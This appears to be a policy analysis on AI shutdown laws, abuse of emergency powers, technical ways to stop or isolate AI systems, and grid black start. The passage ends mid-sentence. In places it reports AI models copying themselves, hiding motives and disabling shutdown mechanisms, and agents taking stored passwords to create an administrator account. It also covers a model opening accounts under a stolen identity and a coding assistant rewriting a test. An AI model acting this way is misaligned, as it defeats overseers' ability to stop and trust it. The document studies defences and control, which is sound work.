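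Without a new law, British ministers could still issue emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, but data center operators would be seeing them for the first time. An amendment from the MP Alex Sobel would have partly addressed this by requiring drills at data centers. Drills would be useful even under the existing law, because operators would learn how long a shutdown takes and which customers it harms. Ministers proposed their own amendment in October, so their September refusal may not be final.

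China has focused on what companies should do. In 2025 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an emergency response guide for providers of generative AI services, which grades incidents by severity and explains how to prepare for and respond to them. The guide is advisory and creates no new power to order a shutdown. Its approach could still complement the American bills, which focus on who may give an order and leave companies to work out their own procedures for the hours before and after it.

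### Objections to a shutdown power

Some critics doubt that an order would work. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's electricity fast enough. In two recent events, on-site backup generators or batteries kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. If a company did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. The AI Kill Switch Act would shorten that process for a cooperative developer, but it would not help officials find the data center running the system.

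The model itself might also resist. Semafor notes that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown mechanism. In July, OpenAI's agents read the company's stored passwords and created an administrator account. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) therefore seems too dismissive in treating as science fiction a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out the people in charge. If such a lockout is plausible, a control that runs on the same servers is weak protection, and the bill does not require a separate one.

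Another objection is that a mandatory shutdown control would give attackers something new to exploit. An article in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorized people use that access. The article acknowledges that the comparison has limits, and they are important. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company and give the government no key, and companies that host models already have ways to cut off users. Still, a single control that can stop a widely used model within minutes would be an attractive target for a hostile state or a disgruntled employee, so the rules should cover its security as well as its speed.

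The sponsors and their allies reply mainly that the alternative is worse. Lieu wants the government to have clear authority and a clear process rather than improvise, as it did with export law. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the controls to brakes, which let cars go fast, and expects companies that can stop their agents to win more customers. If he is right, many companies would build the controls without a law, though the law would still matter for the rest. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Those voters supported companies having the capability, but not necessarily letting a federal official order its use.

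Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would order one, since it names the official and the people to consult. It is less clear about what a shutdown would cover. An "artificial intelligence system" could mean one company's agent or a model that thousands of other products rely on, and shutting down such a model could stop services unrelated to the incident.

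The bill's weakest part is its definition of when the Secretary could order a shutdown. Three of its four triggers require no harm, and experts often dispute a system's "intention" or "goal". The Secretary would make that judgment without a judge's approval, and the administration might already dislike the company involved. The Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the June order against Anthropic, a company he had been fighting since February. A proportionality rule and a later court hearing would limit how a hostile official could use the power, but the company's model could be offline for days before either had any effect.

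## Abuse of emergency powers and the limits that restrain it

The risk that officials would misuse a shutdown power is hard to measure, because no such power exists yet. The best available evidence is how governments have used the emergency powers they already have. American presidents have extended some national emergencies for decades and have recently used others to bypass Congress. Governments elsewhere cut off the internet hundreds of times a year.

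### National emergencies that outlast their causes

In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, as Little recounts for History.com. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and introduced yearly renewal.

Presidents usually renew national emergencies. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Based on its dates, 47 emergencies were clearly still in force, and a few more may have been. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48. More than half of the 47 date from 2015 or earlier. The oldest, concerning Iran, began on 14 November 1979, and President Trump extended it into its 48th year on 3 November 2026. The White House's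 *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) explains that relations are still not normal and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981.

A long emergency is not necessarily an abuse, because most of these declarations support sanctions that would lose their legal basis if the emergency ended. But the record shows that a yearly deadline restrains presidents very little when they can extend it themselves.

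Congress originally had a stronger check, because the 1976 Act let both houses end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983 (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Congress later voted twice to end the emergency that Trump declared in 2019 to fund a border wall, but he vetoed both resolutions, according to POGO, a government watchdog. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

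Presidents long used these powers with some restraint. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not involve the economic powers act, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. From 1981 to January 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies of all kinds per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review (2025). Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term.

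Trump's energy emergency, declared on his first day back in office, was doubtful. The stated reason was an energy shortage, and federal agencies used the emergency to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. Meanwhile, the administration was obstructing wind power, which contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Diamond. A government that feared a shortage would have had little reason to do this. Biden also stretched an emergency power when he cited the COVID-19 emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt, but the Supreme Court blocked him.

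### The tariff ruling

In February 2025 Trump became the first president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. He cited drug trafficking and, from April, trade deficits. The tariffs reached 25% on imports from Canada and Mexico and 145% on some Chinese goods, with a 10% minimum for all trading partners, according to the American Society of International Law.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The act lets the president "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the Court held that the power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

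The ruling came 384 days after the first tariff orders. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion, and within hours of the ruling it imposed replacement tariffs under another law, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Court limited what Trump could do under the trade-deficit emergency but did not decide whether an emergency existed. The emergency remained in effect, and Trump renewed it in March 2026.

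A company whose main model was offline for 384 days would probably lose most of its customers for good. But lower courts can act much faster. In October 2025 a Trump-appointed federal judge in Oregon stopped a National Guard deployment about a week after the order, finding that the President's reasons were "untethered to facts". Five courts also blocked the administration from halting construction of offshore wind farms, even though it cited national security. The wind cases are the closest to an AI shutdown, because in both the government tells a company to stop and relies partly on security claims that are hard for outsiders to check.

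### Internet shutdowns

Many governments already have a kind of kill switch, because they can order telecommunications companies to cut off the internet or block a service. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025 in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*. Access Now, the digital rights group that published the report, had counted 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016, and the seven newcomers in 2025 included the United States, according to The Wire.

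Armed conflict was the most common trigger for internet shutdowns in 2025, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries. Authorities also cut connections around elections and during political tension. The official reason is often national security. Russia, for example, cited the threat of drones. In other years, Iraq has shut down the internet to stop students cheating in exams. Of the 2025 shutdowns, 75 continued into 2026.

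Access Now (2026) calls national security a "pretext" for shutdowns in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, though the threat is sometimes real, as with Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia. A government can respond to a real threat and silence critics with the same order, which can make abuse harder to spot. The shutdown total combines nationwide blackouts with the blocking of single platforms, and some of the increase may come from better detection. Even so, the figures suggest that governments that can easily switch off a network will sometimes do so for political reasons.

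### Emergency constitutions compared

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014.

In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt examined whether constitutional emergency provisions help governments cope with natural disasters. They scored constitutions by how much the emergency rules favour the executive, then compared the scores with the number of deaths, controlling for the severity of each disaster. More people died where the rules favoured the executive more. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

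These are correlations, and countries with weak institutions may both favour strong executives and handle disasters badly. The studies also cover broad constitutional powers, whereas an AI shutdown law could be limited to one kind of order. Still, the studies are evidence against the assumption that more emergency power means a better response.

### How officials could abuse an AI shutdown power

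The most obvious abuse would be to punish a company that the government dislikes. Under a broad trigger like those in the AI Kill Switch Act, most large developers would probably have had a qualifying incident, such as a coding assistant rewriting a test. The Secretary could overlook these incidents at friendly companies and act on one at a critic's company.

Selective enforcement could also help a rival. If two companies sell similar models and the government shuts one model down for two weeks, many of its customers will switch to the other, and some will stay. An official with financial or political ties to the second company might overestimate the evidence against the first.

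A government could also shut down an AI service before an election. Many people ask chatbots about the news, and a ruling party might believe that a popular model favours its opponents. Suppose the Secretary ordered a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act on the Thursday before a Tuesday election. Even if the company asked for reconsideration the same day, the Secretary's answer would not be due until election day, so only a court could restore the service in time. Such a motive is plausible. After the 2020 election, one of Trump's lawyers urged him to seize voting machines under the economic powers act, and Goitein reports that Trump seriously considered it.

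Officials might never need to issue an order, because a threat can be enough to make a company comply. The Defense Department's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic was such a threat. A threatened company has no order to appeal, and if it gives in quietly, the public may never find out. The U.S. Supreme Court provided some protection in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), ruling unanimously that officials may not use threats against private companies to punish or suppress speech. But to use that protection, a company must be willing to sue a government that regulates it and may also be its customer.

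### Checks before an order and checks after it

Some safeguards apply before an order takes effect, so they lengthen the authorization step and the response time R. Others apply afterwards and add nothing to R, but a wrongful order continues to do harm until they take effect. The delays in the table are rough estimates for a government that has set up the procedure in advance.

| Safeguard | When it applies | Delay to the first order | Abuse it restrains best |
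|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Before | Hours or days, to collect the evidence | Punishing a critic or helping a rival over a trivial incident |
| Second signatory | Before | Minutes to hours, if someone is on call | One official acting on a grudge or a private interest |
| Automatic expiry | After | None | Leaving a temporary shutdown in place indefinitely |
| Rising majorities | After | None | Repeated renewal by the president's own party |
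| Court review | After | None, unless a court suspends the order | Orders without real evidence |
| Compensation | After | None in law, but officials may hesitate | Careless orders |
| Published reports | After | None | Selective enforcement, and threats if the reports cover them |

A narrow trigger lists the facts that officials must establish before they act, which gives judges something to check. According to Diamond, nearly 100 American emergency provisions have no meaningful condition except that the president has declared an emergency, and courts often refuse to question the declaration. But a narrow trigger can rule out an order altogether if the emergency takes a form the drafters did not expect.

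A second signatory is useful only if they are independent of the first. Two cabinet members appointed by the same president may share the same grudge, and a duty to consult, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, does not let the other official refuse. A judge on call would be a much better choice. In the invented example, waiting two hours for a judge's signature would lengthen the prepared government's five-day response by less than 2%, and waiting 12 hours would lengthen it to five and a half days. The delay would change the outcome only if the response window W closed during those extra hours.

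Automatic expiry forces the government to justify a shutdown again, but it works poorly when the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it, as the 47 national emergencies still in effect show. Expiry can also end a measure by accident. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. If a shutdown order lapsed the same way, a dangerous model could legally go back online.

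In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making states of emergency progressively harder to renew. The executive could act alone for about a week, after which the emergency would need a simple majority in the legislature to continue for about two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which the first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%.

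In the US Senate, Ackerman's rule would let 21 of the 100 members end an emergency after about six months. At present, 34 senators can keep one going by sustaining the president's veto. The rule's early votes would probably be its weakest part. When senators proposed in 2019 that Congress should have to approve new emergencies, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most of them, though emergencies might be fewer or shorter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

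A week is a long time for an AI shutdown to continue without outside approval. In the later votes, a small minority could put a rogue model back online or demand something in return for its support. Ackerman's rule would therefore suit a broad AI emergency, such as one that closed many data centers for months, better than an order against one model. If a single model was still too dangerous to run after six months, Congress would have had time to pass an ordinary law about it.

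Court review after an emergency order can protect a company only if it is quick and covers the facts. Diamond suggests that judges should take a "harder look" at emergency actions by a government with a record of bad faith, by holding hearings on the evidence and examining whether the stated reason is a pretext. An AI case would be technically harder, because the judge might have to decide whether a model had concealed its intentions. A law could let the order take effect at once but make it lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it. The company would then not have to wait a year for a ruling. Three days might be too short for a full technical hearing, but it should be long enough for a judge to identify an order with almost no evidence behind it.

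Compensation would make a wrongful order less damaging to the company and might make officials more careful. Companies that expected to be paid might also obey faster. The effect on officials depends on which orders count as wrongful. If the government had to pay whenever an alarm turned out to be false, officials might hesitate in a real emergency, when the evidence is usually incomplete. If it paid only for orders made in bad faith, companies hit by honest mistakes would get nothing. One solution is to pay for honest mistakes from a central fund, so officials don't have to worry about their agency's budget, and to discipline officials who act in bad faith.

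Published reports take little effort to produce and would help outsiders spot a pattern, such as repeated action against one company while similar incidents elsewhere go unpunished. They should cover demands and threats as well as formal orders, because the other checks that apply afterward all depend on a formal order. Outsiders can count internet shutdowns because users notice when their connections fail, but they would not notice a private threat to shut down a model. The government could withhold technical details that would help an attacker and still publish the company's name, the legal basis and the duration.

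### The risk of misuse and the risk of improvisation

People who expect any shutdown power to be misused have a good deal of evidence. In 1952, in the case that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Charles (2026) raises the same fear about the AI Kill Switch Act in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, whose headline describes the Act as letting the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an overstatement, because the bill has triggers and a proportionality rule. But presidents showed restraint with the National Emergencies Act for decades before one began to use it freely, so restraint by several presidents does not guarantee that the next will use a power safely.

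Supporters of a shutdown law answer that a president facing a dangerous AI system would act even if Congress had passed no suitable statute, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. Public pressure to act could be strong, since half of American adults already favour pausing AI development, according to a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power to a moderately dangerous system running on hardware they can identify, but found no fast and lawful way to do it. Officials might then stretch another law or pressure the company in private.

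Critics of a new law can cite the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic as an abuse, while supporters can cite it as an improvisation. They disagree mainly about whether the law would replace this kind of improvisation or just give officials one more option. The replacement tariffs support the critics' view, since a president who lost one power turned to another within hours.

Congress could reduce this problem by making the new law the only way to order an AI shutdown. It did something similar in 1978, when it made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and ordinary criminal law the only legal means of conducting certain kinds of wiretapping. President George W. Bush still authorized warrantless wiretapping after the 11 September 2001 attacks. An exclusivity clause therefore cannot guarantee that presidents will obey it, but it would give a company a much simpler argument in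 court.

Reform of the older powers has support from both left and right. In October 2024, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity signed a joint letter urging Congress to pursue it, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. But Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers. A new shutdown law may be easier to limit than an old one, because a president who wants the power has to accept the conditions that come with it. Congress would lose that leverage once it passed the law, so it would need to include the expiry date and court review from the start.

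## Shutting down and isolating AI systems

An order to shut down an AI system works only if someone has a working way to stop it and knows which machines it runs on. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching a system off works when people can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. A chatbot on its developer's own servers usually meets these conditions. But an agent that has copied itself to strangers' computers may be impossible to trace, and stopping a model that hospitals rely on could do more harm than the incident.

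### What can be switched off, and by whom

In their brief on kill switches, Feldgoise and colleagues explain that people can intervene at many levels, from the hardware that runs a model to the software and networks it acts through. Each level has an owner who has technical control over it and may not be the model's developer. Most levels allow both narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or everything in the building.

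The table applies this approach to six levels. The speeds are rough estimates for an organization that has prepared.

| What to switch off | Who controls it | What must exist beforehand | Speed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and credentials | The developer, or the business using the agent | A register of which agent holds which passwords and keys | Seconds to minutes | Other work on the same account |
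| The model service | The developer | A tested stop command that also prevents automatic restarts | Minutes | Every product that relies on the model |
| Rented cloud servers | The cloud company | Staff on call, and records linking servers to customers | Minutes to hours | The customer's other programs |
| Chips | The data center operator, or whoever issues the chips' licences | Remote power controls, or licensed chips | Minutes by remote control, days or weeks by letting a licence expire | Everything else running on those chips |
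| The building's power | The operator. The utility controls only the grid supply | A procedure that covers generators and batteries | Minutes to hours | Every customer in the building |
| The network | The operator and telecommunications companies | A map of every connection, including backup links | Minutes to hours | All online services in the building |

Cancelling credentials is usually the narrowest measure. An agent needs passwords and digital keys to read files, make payments or run programs, so it can do much less without them, even if the model keeps running. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then block the credentials involved. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is believable for credentials the product manages, but less so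 for stolen ones, like those OpenAI's agents took in July.

Developers already have much of what they need to control a model service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and found that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already run. But this holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capabilities. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

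If a model has escaped onto rented machines, the cloud company matters more than the developer. In the Virginia example, the company could suspend the account that the model opened with a stolen identity. If the model had opened 20 accounts under different names, the company would have to find the other 19, and it may know little about what its customers run.

Cutting the network connections is often a better first step than cutting power to the building where an AI model runs. It stops the model from reaching anything outside and preserves the machines' working memory, which investigators may need, but the model can still damage whatever is inside the building. A power cut erases that memory, and somebody usually has to switch off the backup generators and batteries too.

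Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials ask where an incident is coming from, how to halt it with the least disruption, who owns that control, how to contact them, and how to verify the result. Starting with the narrowest measure avoids needless disruption, but every failed attempt uses up part of the response window W. If W is one hour and staff need 20 minutes to apply a measure and check whether it worked, they can try only three measures. With so little time, they should probably start with a broad measure and restore the harmless services afterwards.

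### A full shutdown of one model

Suppose a company serves one model from five data centers. It owns two and rents servers in two more. In the fifth, a bank runs the model on the bank's own cloud account under a contract with the company. The company then decides to stop the model everywhere.

Staff first locate the running copies of the model. The company's software lists 4,000, but records of who has loaded the weights show 4,012. A research team started the other 12 for an experiment. A single list can easily miss copies like these. Staff also need to know where the company stores the weights, since anyone with access to a stored file could start the model again.

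Next, staff stop the copies from acting. Large services use software that automatically replaces any copy that fails or is stopped, so staff have to turn it off first. They then refuse new requests, cancel the agents' credentials and cut the machines' outside connections, which leaves the copies running but unable to reach anything else.

Staff save the evidence before ending the programs, because an agent's working memory disappears when its program ends. They copy that memory and the activity logs, and lock the stored weights so that only investigators can open them. If they had failed to cut the connections, they would have to end the programs at once and lose some of the evidence.

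People who did not carry out the shutdown confirm it by sending test requests from outside, trying the cancelled credentials, and checking that the machines' electricity use has dropped. They also search the logs for anything the agents started elsewhere. A program an agent left on another company's server would keep running, and a person might still act on an instruction the agent had emailed.

The shutdown isn't complete until the slowest site has stopped. If each of the five data centers has a 95% chance of stopping within ten minutes, and they fail independently, the chance that all five stop in time is only 77%. Raising each site's chance to 99% would raise the combined chance to 95%. The bank's data center is probably the least likely to stop in time, because the company depends on the bank's staff to answer the phone.

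### Keeping dependent services running

Customers need a substitute for the model, and the obvious one is the company's previous model. It needs separate chips, because the stopped machines are unavailable until staff have saved the evidence and cleared them for reuse. Suppose the company keeps enough spare chips for 15% of its normal traffic, and hospitals, emergency services and payment systems account for 10%. All of these users can switch within minutes if the company has already ranked its customers, but if it shares the spare capacity equally, a hospital will get only 15% of what it needs.

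An older model from the same company may have the same fault. For the most important services, a model from another developer or a manual procedure is a safer backup, though staff have to practise using it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown or a safe return to an earlier version. If such a dependency appears, the AI may not continue with safety-relevant actions until people can shut it down again. The rule would be hard to enforce because a developer often cannot see how its customers use a model. Customers can take some precautions themselves, and TechTarget advises companies' technology chiefs to consider writing intervention capabilities into their contracts with AI vendors, even before a law requires it.

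### Stolen and openly released weights

The shutdown above works only if the company knows where its model is running and can reach those machines. Once someone has stolen the weights or the developer has published them, the company can shut down only its own service. Officials would have to find every other copy and stop it using the controls of whoever owns the cloud, building or network where it runs.

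Stopping most copies of a model may not be enough. If 1,000 people have downloaded it and officials manage to stop 99% of the copies, ten will remain, and their owners can make more. Owners can also retrain a model to remove its built-in safeguards. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's power to suspend an account, can still work after this retraining, according to Ansari, but only where the model runs on somebody else's platform.

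*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore concentrates on preventing the spread of dangerous models through stronger security for weights, limits on open release, and models that run only on particular hardware. It rates security for weights as needing significant effort, and considers hardware-specific models much less developed. A drawback of these measures is that users sometimes benefit from a model that nobody else can switch off, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July break-in.

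### Chips that need a renewable licence

A control built into AI chips could work even against a thief who had a model's weights. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that AI chips should need a valid "operating license" to run (CNAS, 2024). Each chip would check its licence cryptographically, and the issuer could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the chip could make this check without an internet connection. Its owner would renew the licence periodically, online or by physical delivery, and an expired licence would slow the chip or shut it off.

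The length of a licence determines how useful this would be in an emergency. With 30-day licences and evenly spread renewal dates, chips would keep running for an average of 15 days after the issuer decided to stop them. One-day licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but a day-long failure of the renewal system would stop every chip, including those doing essential work.

CNAS suggested starting gradually with firmware updates (changes to a chip's built-in software) for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. A delay of a few weeks matters much less for countering smuggling than for stopping a rogue AI.

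Progress since 2024 seems to have been mostly theoretical. A later design would put thousands of security blocks on each chip, each checking the licence separately, so that an attacker could not defeat the control at a single point. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists protection against tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem. The same year, Barnett and colleagues gave chip-based controls on AI use their lowest readiness grade, meaning that not even working prototypes existed. In September 2026 Axios still presented the licensed chip as a proposal. It reported that versions of the technology exist but that, according to CNAS, they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

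Even a finished design would take years to matter, because existing chips would still work without a licence. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip needed a licence from the start of such a period, unlicensed chips would provide about a tenth of the total at the end. But that tenth would equal all the AI computing power at the start, which is plenty for a rogue system.

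In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro (2024) argues that the controls could also make American chips more expensive and less competitive, and that users at home and abroad would worry that the US government could shut down their computers unilaterally. Foreign buyers could choose chips without them, and CNAS accepts that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would reassure buyers but slow the response.

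### When an AI has already spread

Barnett and colleagues' paper is mainly about planned halts to AI development, but an appendix lists measures for an emergency. The first task is to find the hardware a rogue AI is running on, for example by tracing its internet addresses. If the AI has reached only a few data centers, officials can easily locate them and switch them off. If many copies are running on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, finding them all may be effectively impossible.

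Other measures would slow the AI's spread. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites could check customers' identities more strictly, to make it harder for an AI to rent servers, move money or hire people. Companies could find and fix security flaws in advance, and governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with a rogue AI. The appendix also recommends circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, to stop one failure from causing others.

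Identity checks, repairs and circuit breakers are good investments even if no AI escapes, because they also protect against fraud, ordinary hacking and accidents. A strict identity check might have stopped the model in Virginia from opening its account. The appendix's last resorts are far more doubtful. They include shutting down parts of the power grid, using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and deploying cyberweapons. Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely.

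*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three options that could in principle have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. It considers only an extreme case, in which the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of detonations, and nobody can predict how much damage they would do, because buildings shield the equipment inside. Large computing facilities might be fairly well protected while the electricity grid could be badly damaged, so the pulses might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a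 nuclear attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the global internet would make it harder for an AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. But the internet has few central points of control, and many of the organizations that run it are outside the United States. A capable AI might find other routes, and the copies already running would survive. People would then have to remove those copies without the internet to organize the work. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems.

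The remaining option is to release specialized AI tools against a rogue AI. Some would compete with it for computing power, while others would find and delete it. This would be the most targeted approach, but it is speculative, and the tools could also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably defend against an AI that has spread worldwide, that countries need to coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a situation is paramount. The analysis is preliminary, but these conclusions seem sound for the extreme case. They should not discourage preparation for smaller ones. Vermeer does not assess local measures such as cutting power to data centers, and expects options with less collateral damage to be better when officials can identify specific targets. Barnett and colleagues likewise consider an AI relatively straightforward to shut down while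 it is confined to data centers. Shutdown controls are therefore most valuable before an AI spreads beyond data centers.

### Disconnecting vital services so they can run alone

If officials cannot stop an AI, they can still disconnect the services people most need from outside networks. A water company that can operate without those connections is much harder to attack, unless the attacker is already inside its systems. Isolation can lengthen W by limiting the damage an AI can do while responders look for it, though it does not shorten the response time R.

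On 5 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare infrastructure operators for this. The initiative is not binding, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). CISA asks operators to plan for a crisis in which telephone networks, the internet and suppliers are unreliable and attackers may already have access to their control systems. On 28 July CISA (2026) announced a detailed guide, produced with the FBI and agencies from Australia and other countries.

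That guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), is about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and electrical switches. Its authors had state-backed hackers and criminals in mind, but the same measures would work against an AI. They describe six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service.
2. List the critical customers and decide how much power, water or other service they must receive.
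3. Group the systems by importance and by exposure to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems.
5. Build points at which staff can cut those connections.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The plan should work in stages. In the guide's example, an electricity transmission company sets a trigger for each stage in advance. It first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then access from its offices. Next it cuts all links between its business and control networks, and then the less important links to other companies' control systems. In the last stage, it isolates the vital systems completely.

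Hidden dependencies are the main technical difficulty in isolating a system. A control room may use the same login system, clock signal, data storage or backups as the company's offices. If staff cut the connection, operators might no longer be able to log in. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only some may miss a dependency. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan.

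Many companies divide their networks with software settings, which are cheap and quick to change, but an intruder who controls the network equipment can change them back. The guide accepts such settings only as a temporary measure and calls for separate cables, switches and computers. Utilities spread over a large area often have to send data over a telecommunications company's lines, so they cannot physically isolate every site. The guide tells them to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything they send.

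Hospitals are harder to isolate than power stations because they constantly exchange records, test results and orders with other organizations. In *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026), the American Hospital Association welcomes CI Fortify, whose recovery measures include backing up critical files and practising a switch to manual systems. For services that cannot disconnect completely, the joint guide recommends stronger protection at the network's edge and the ability to rebuild vital systems quickly. Disconnecting would cut a hospital off from any AI model it uses in the cloud, so the hospital needs the same backup as it would if the model were shut down.

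In October 2025, Australia issued guidance asking operators to be able to keep critical services running for three months without outside connections, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. That would cover most emergencies in which responders need weeks to find and remove an AI. Vermeer warns that an internet shutdown without preparation would cause massive economic harm, but a government could disconnect a region with much less harm to people if its hospitals and utilities could run without outside connections.

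Long isolation creates risks of its own. Systems miss security updates, outside experts cannot monitor them, and staff who carry in data on portable drives may also bring in malware. Many operators would also need the same engineers, fuel and chemicals at once. Reconnecting may be the most dangerous moment, because systems that are months behind on updates would be exposed to any copies of the AI that responders had missed. An isolation plan therefore needs conditions for reconnecting systems as well as for disconnecting them.

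## Restarting a power grid after a total blackout

Hospitals and water companies can run on their own generators for a while, but a region cannot manage for long without its power grid. An AI-driven attack could black out a grid, and Barnett and colleagues list partial grid shutdowns among the last resorts against an AI that has spread. In either case, the harm depends largely on how long the power stays off. In June 2026, the acting head of CISA called major infrastructure disruptions inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

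*Black start* means restarting a grid after a total blackout without electricity from outside. Unlike most preparations for AI emergencies, it has mandatory standards, regular tests, large exercises and a record of real cases.

### How a black start works

A large power plant needs a lot of electricity to run its own equipment. A coal plant needs pumps to feed water to its boiler, fans to supply air and mills to crush the coal. In a 500-megawatt plant, this equipment might use about 30 megawatts. The grid normally supplies that power while the plant starts up, but after a total blackout it can't, so operators have to begin with a plant that needs very little. Many hydroelectric plants can start this way, because a battery or small diesel generator can open the gates that let water turn the turbine. Some gas turbines can also start without the grid, using a diesel engine or batteries.

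The restart then goes roughly as follows:

1. Operators open switches across the dead grid, so that no customer or line draws power before they are ready.
2. Staff at the black-start plant start a generator and energize its bus, the set of metal conductors that links the generator to the power lines.
3. Operators send power along a chosen route, called a cranking path, to a larger plant, which uses it to run its pumps and fans and start up.
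4. They reconnect customers in small blocks as more generators come on.
5. Other crews do the same elsewhere, which creates several separate "islands" of working grid.
6. Operators join the islands to one another and to any neighbouring grid that still has power.

The cranking path is delicate because voltage tends to rise on a long high-voltage line with few customers, and the excess can damage equipment or trip the line. Operators therefore energize the path in sections and connect some customers along the way to steady the voltage.

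They reconnect customers in blocks to protect the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers suddenly draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Each generator has a governor, a device that adds fuel or water when the machine slows. With a common governor setting of 5%, the frequency settles below 60 hertz by about

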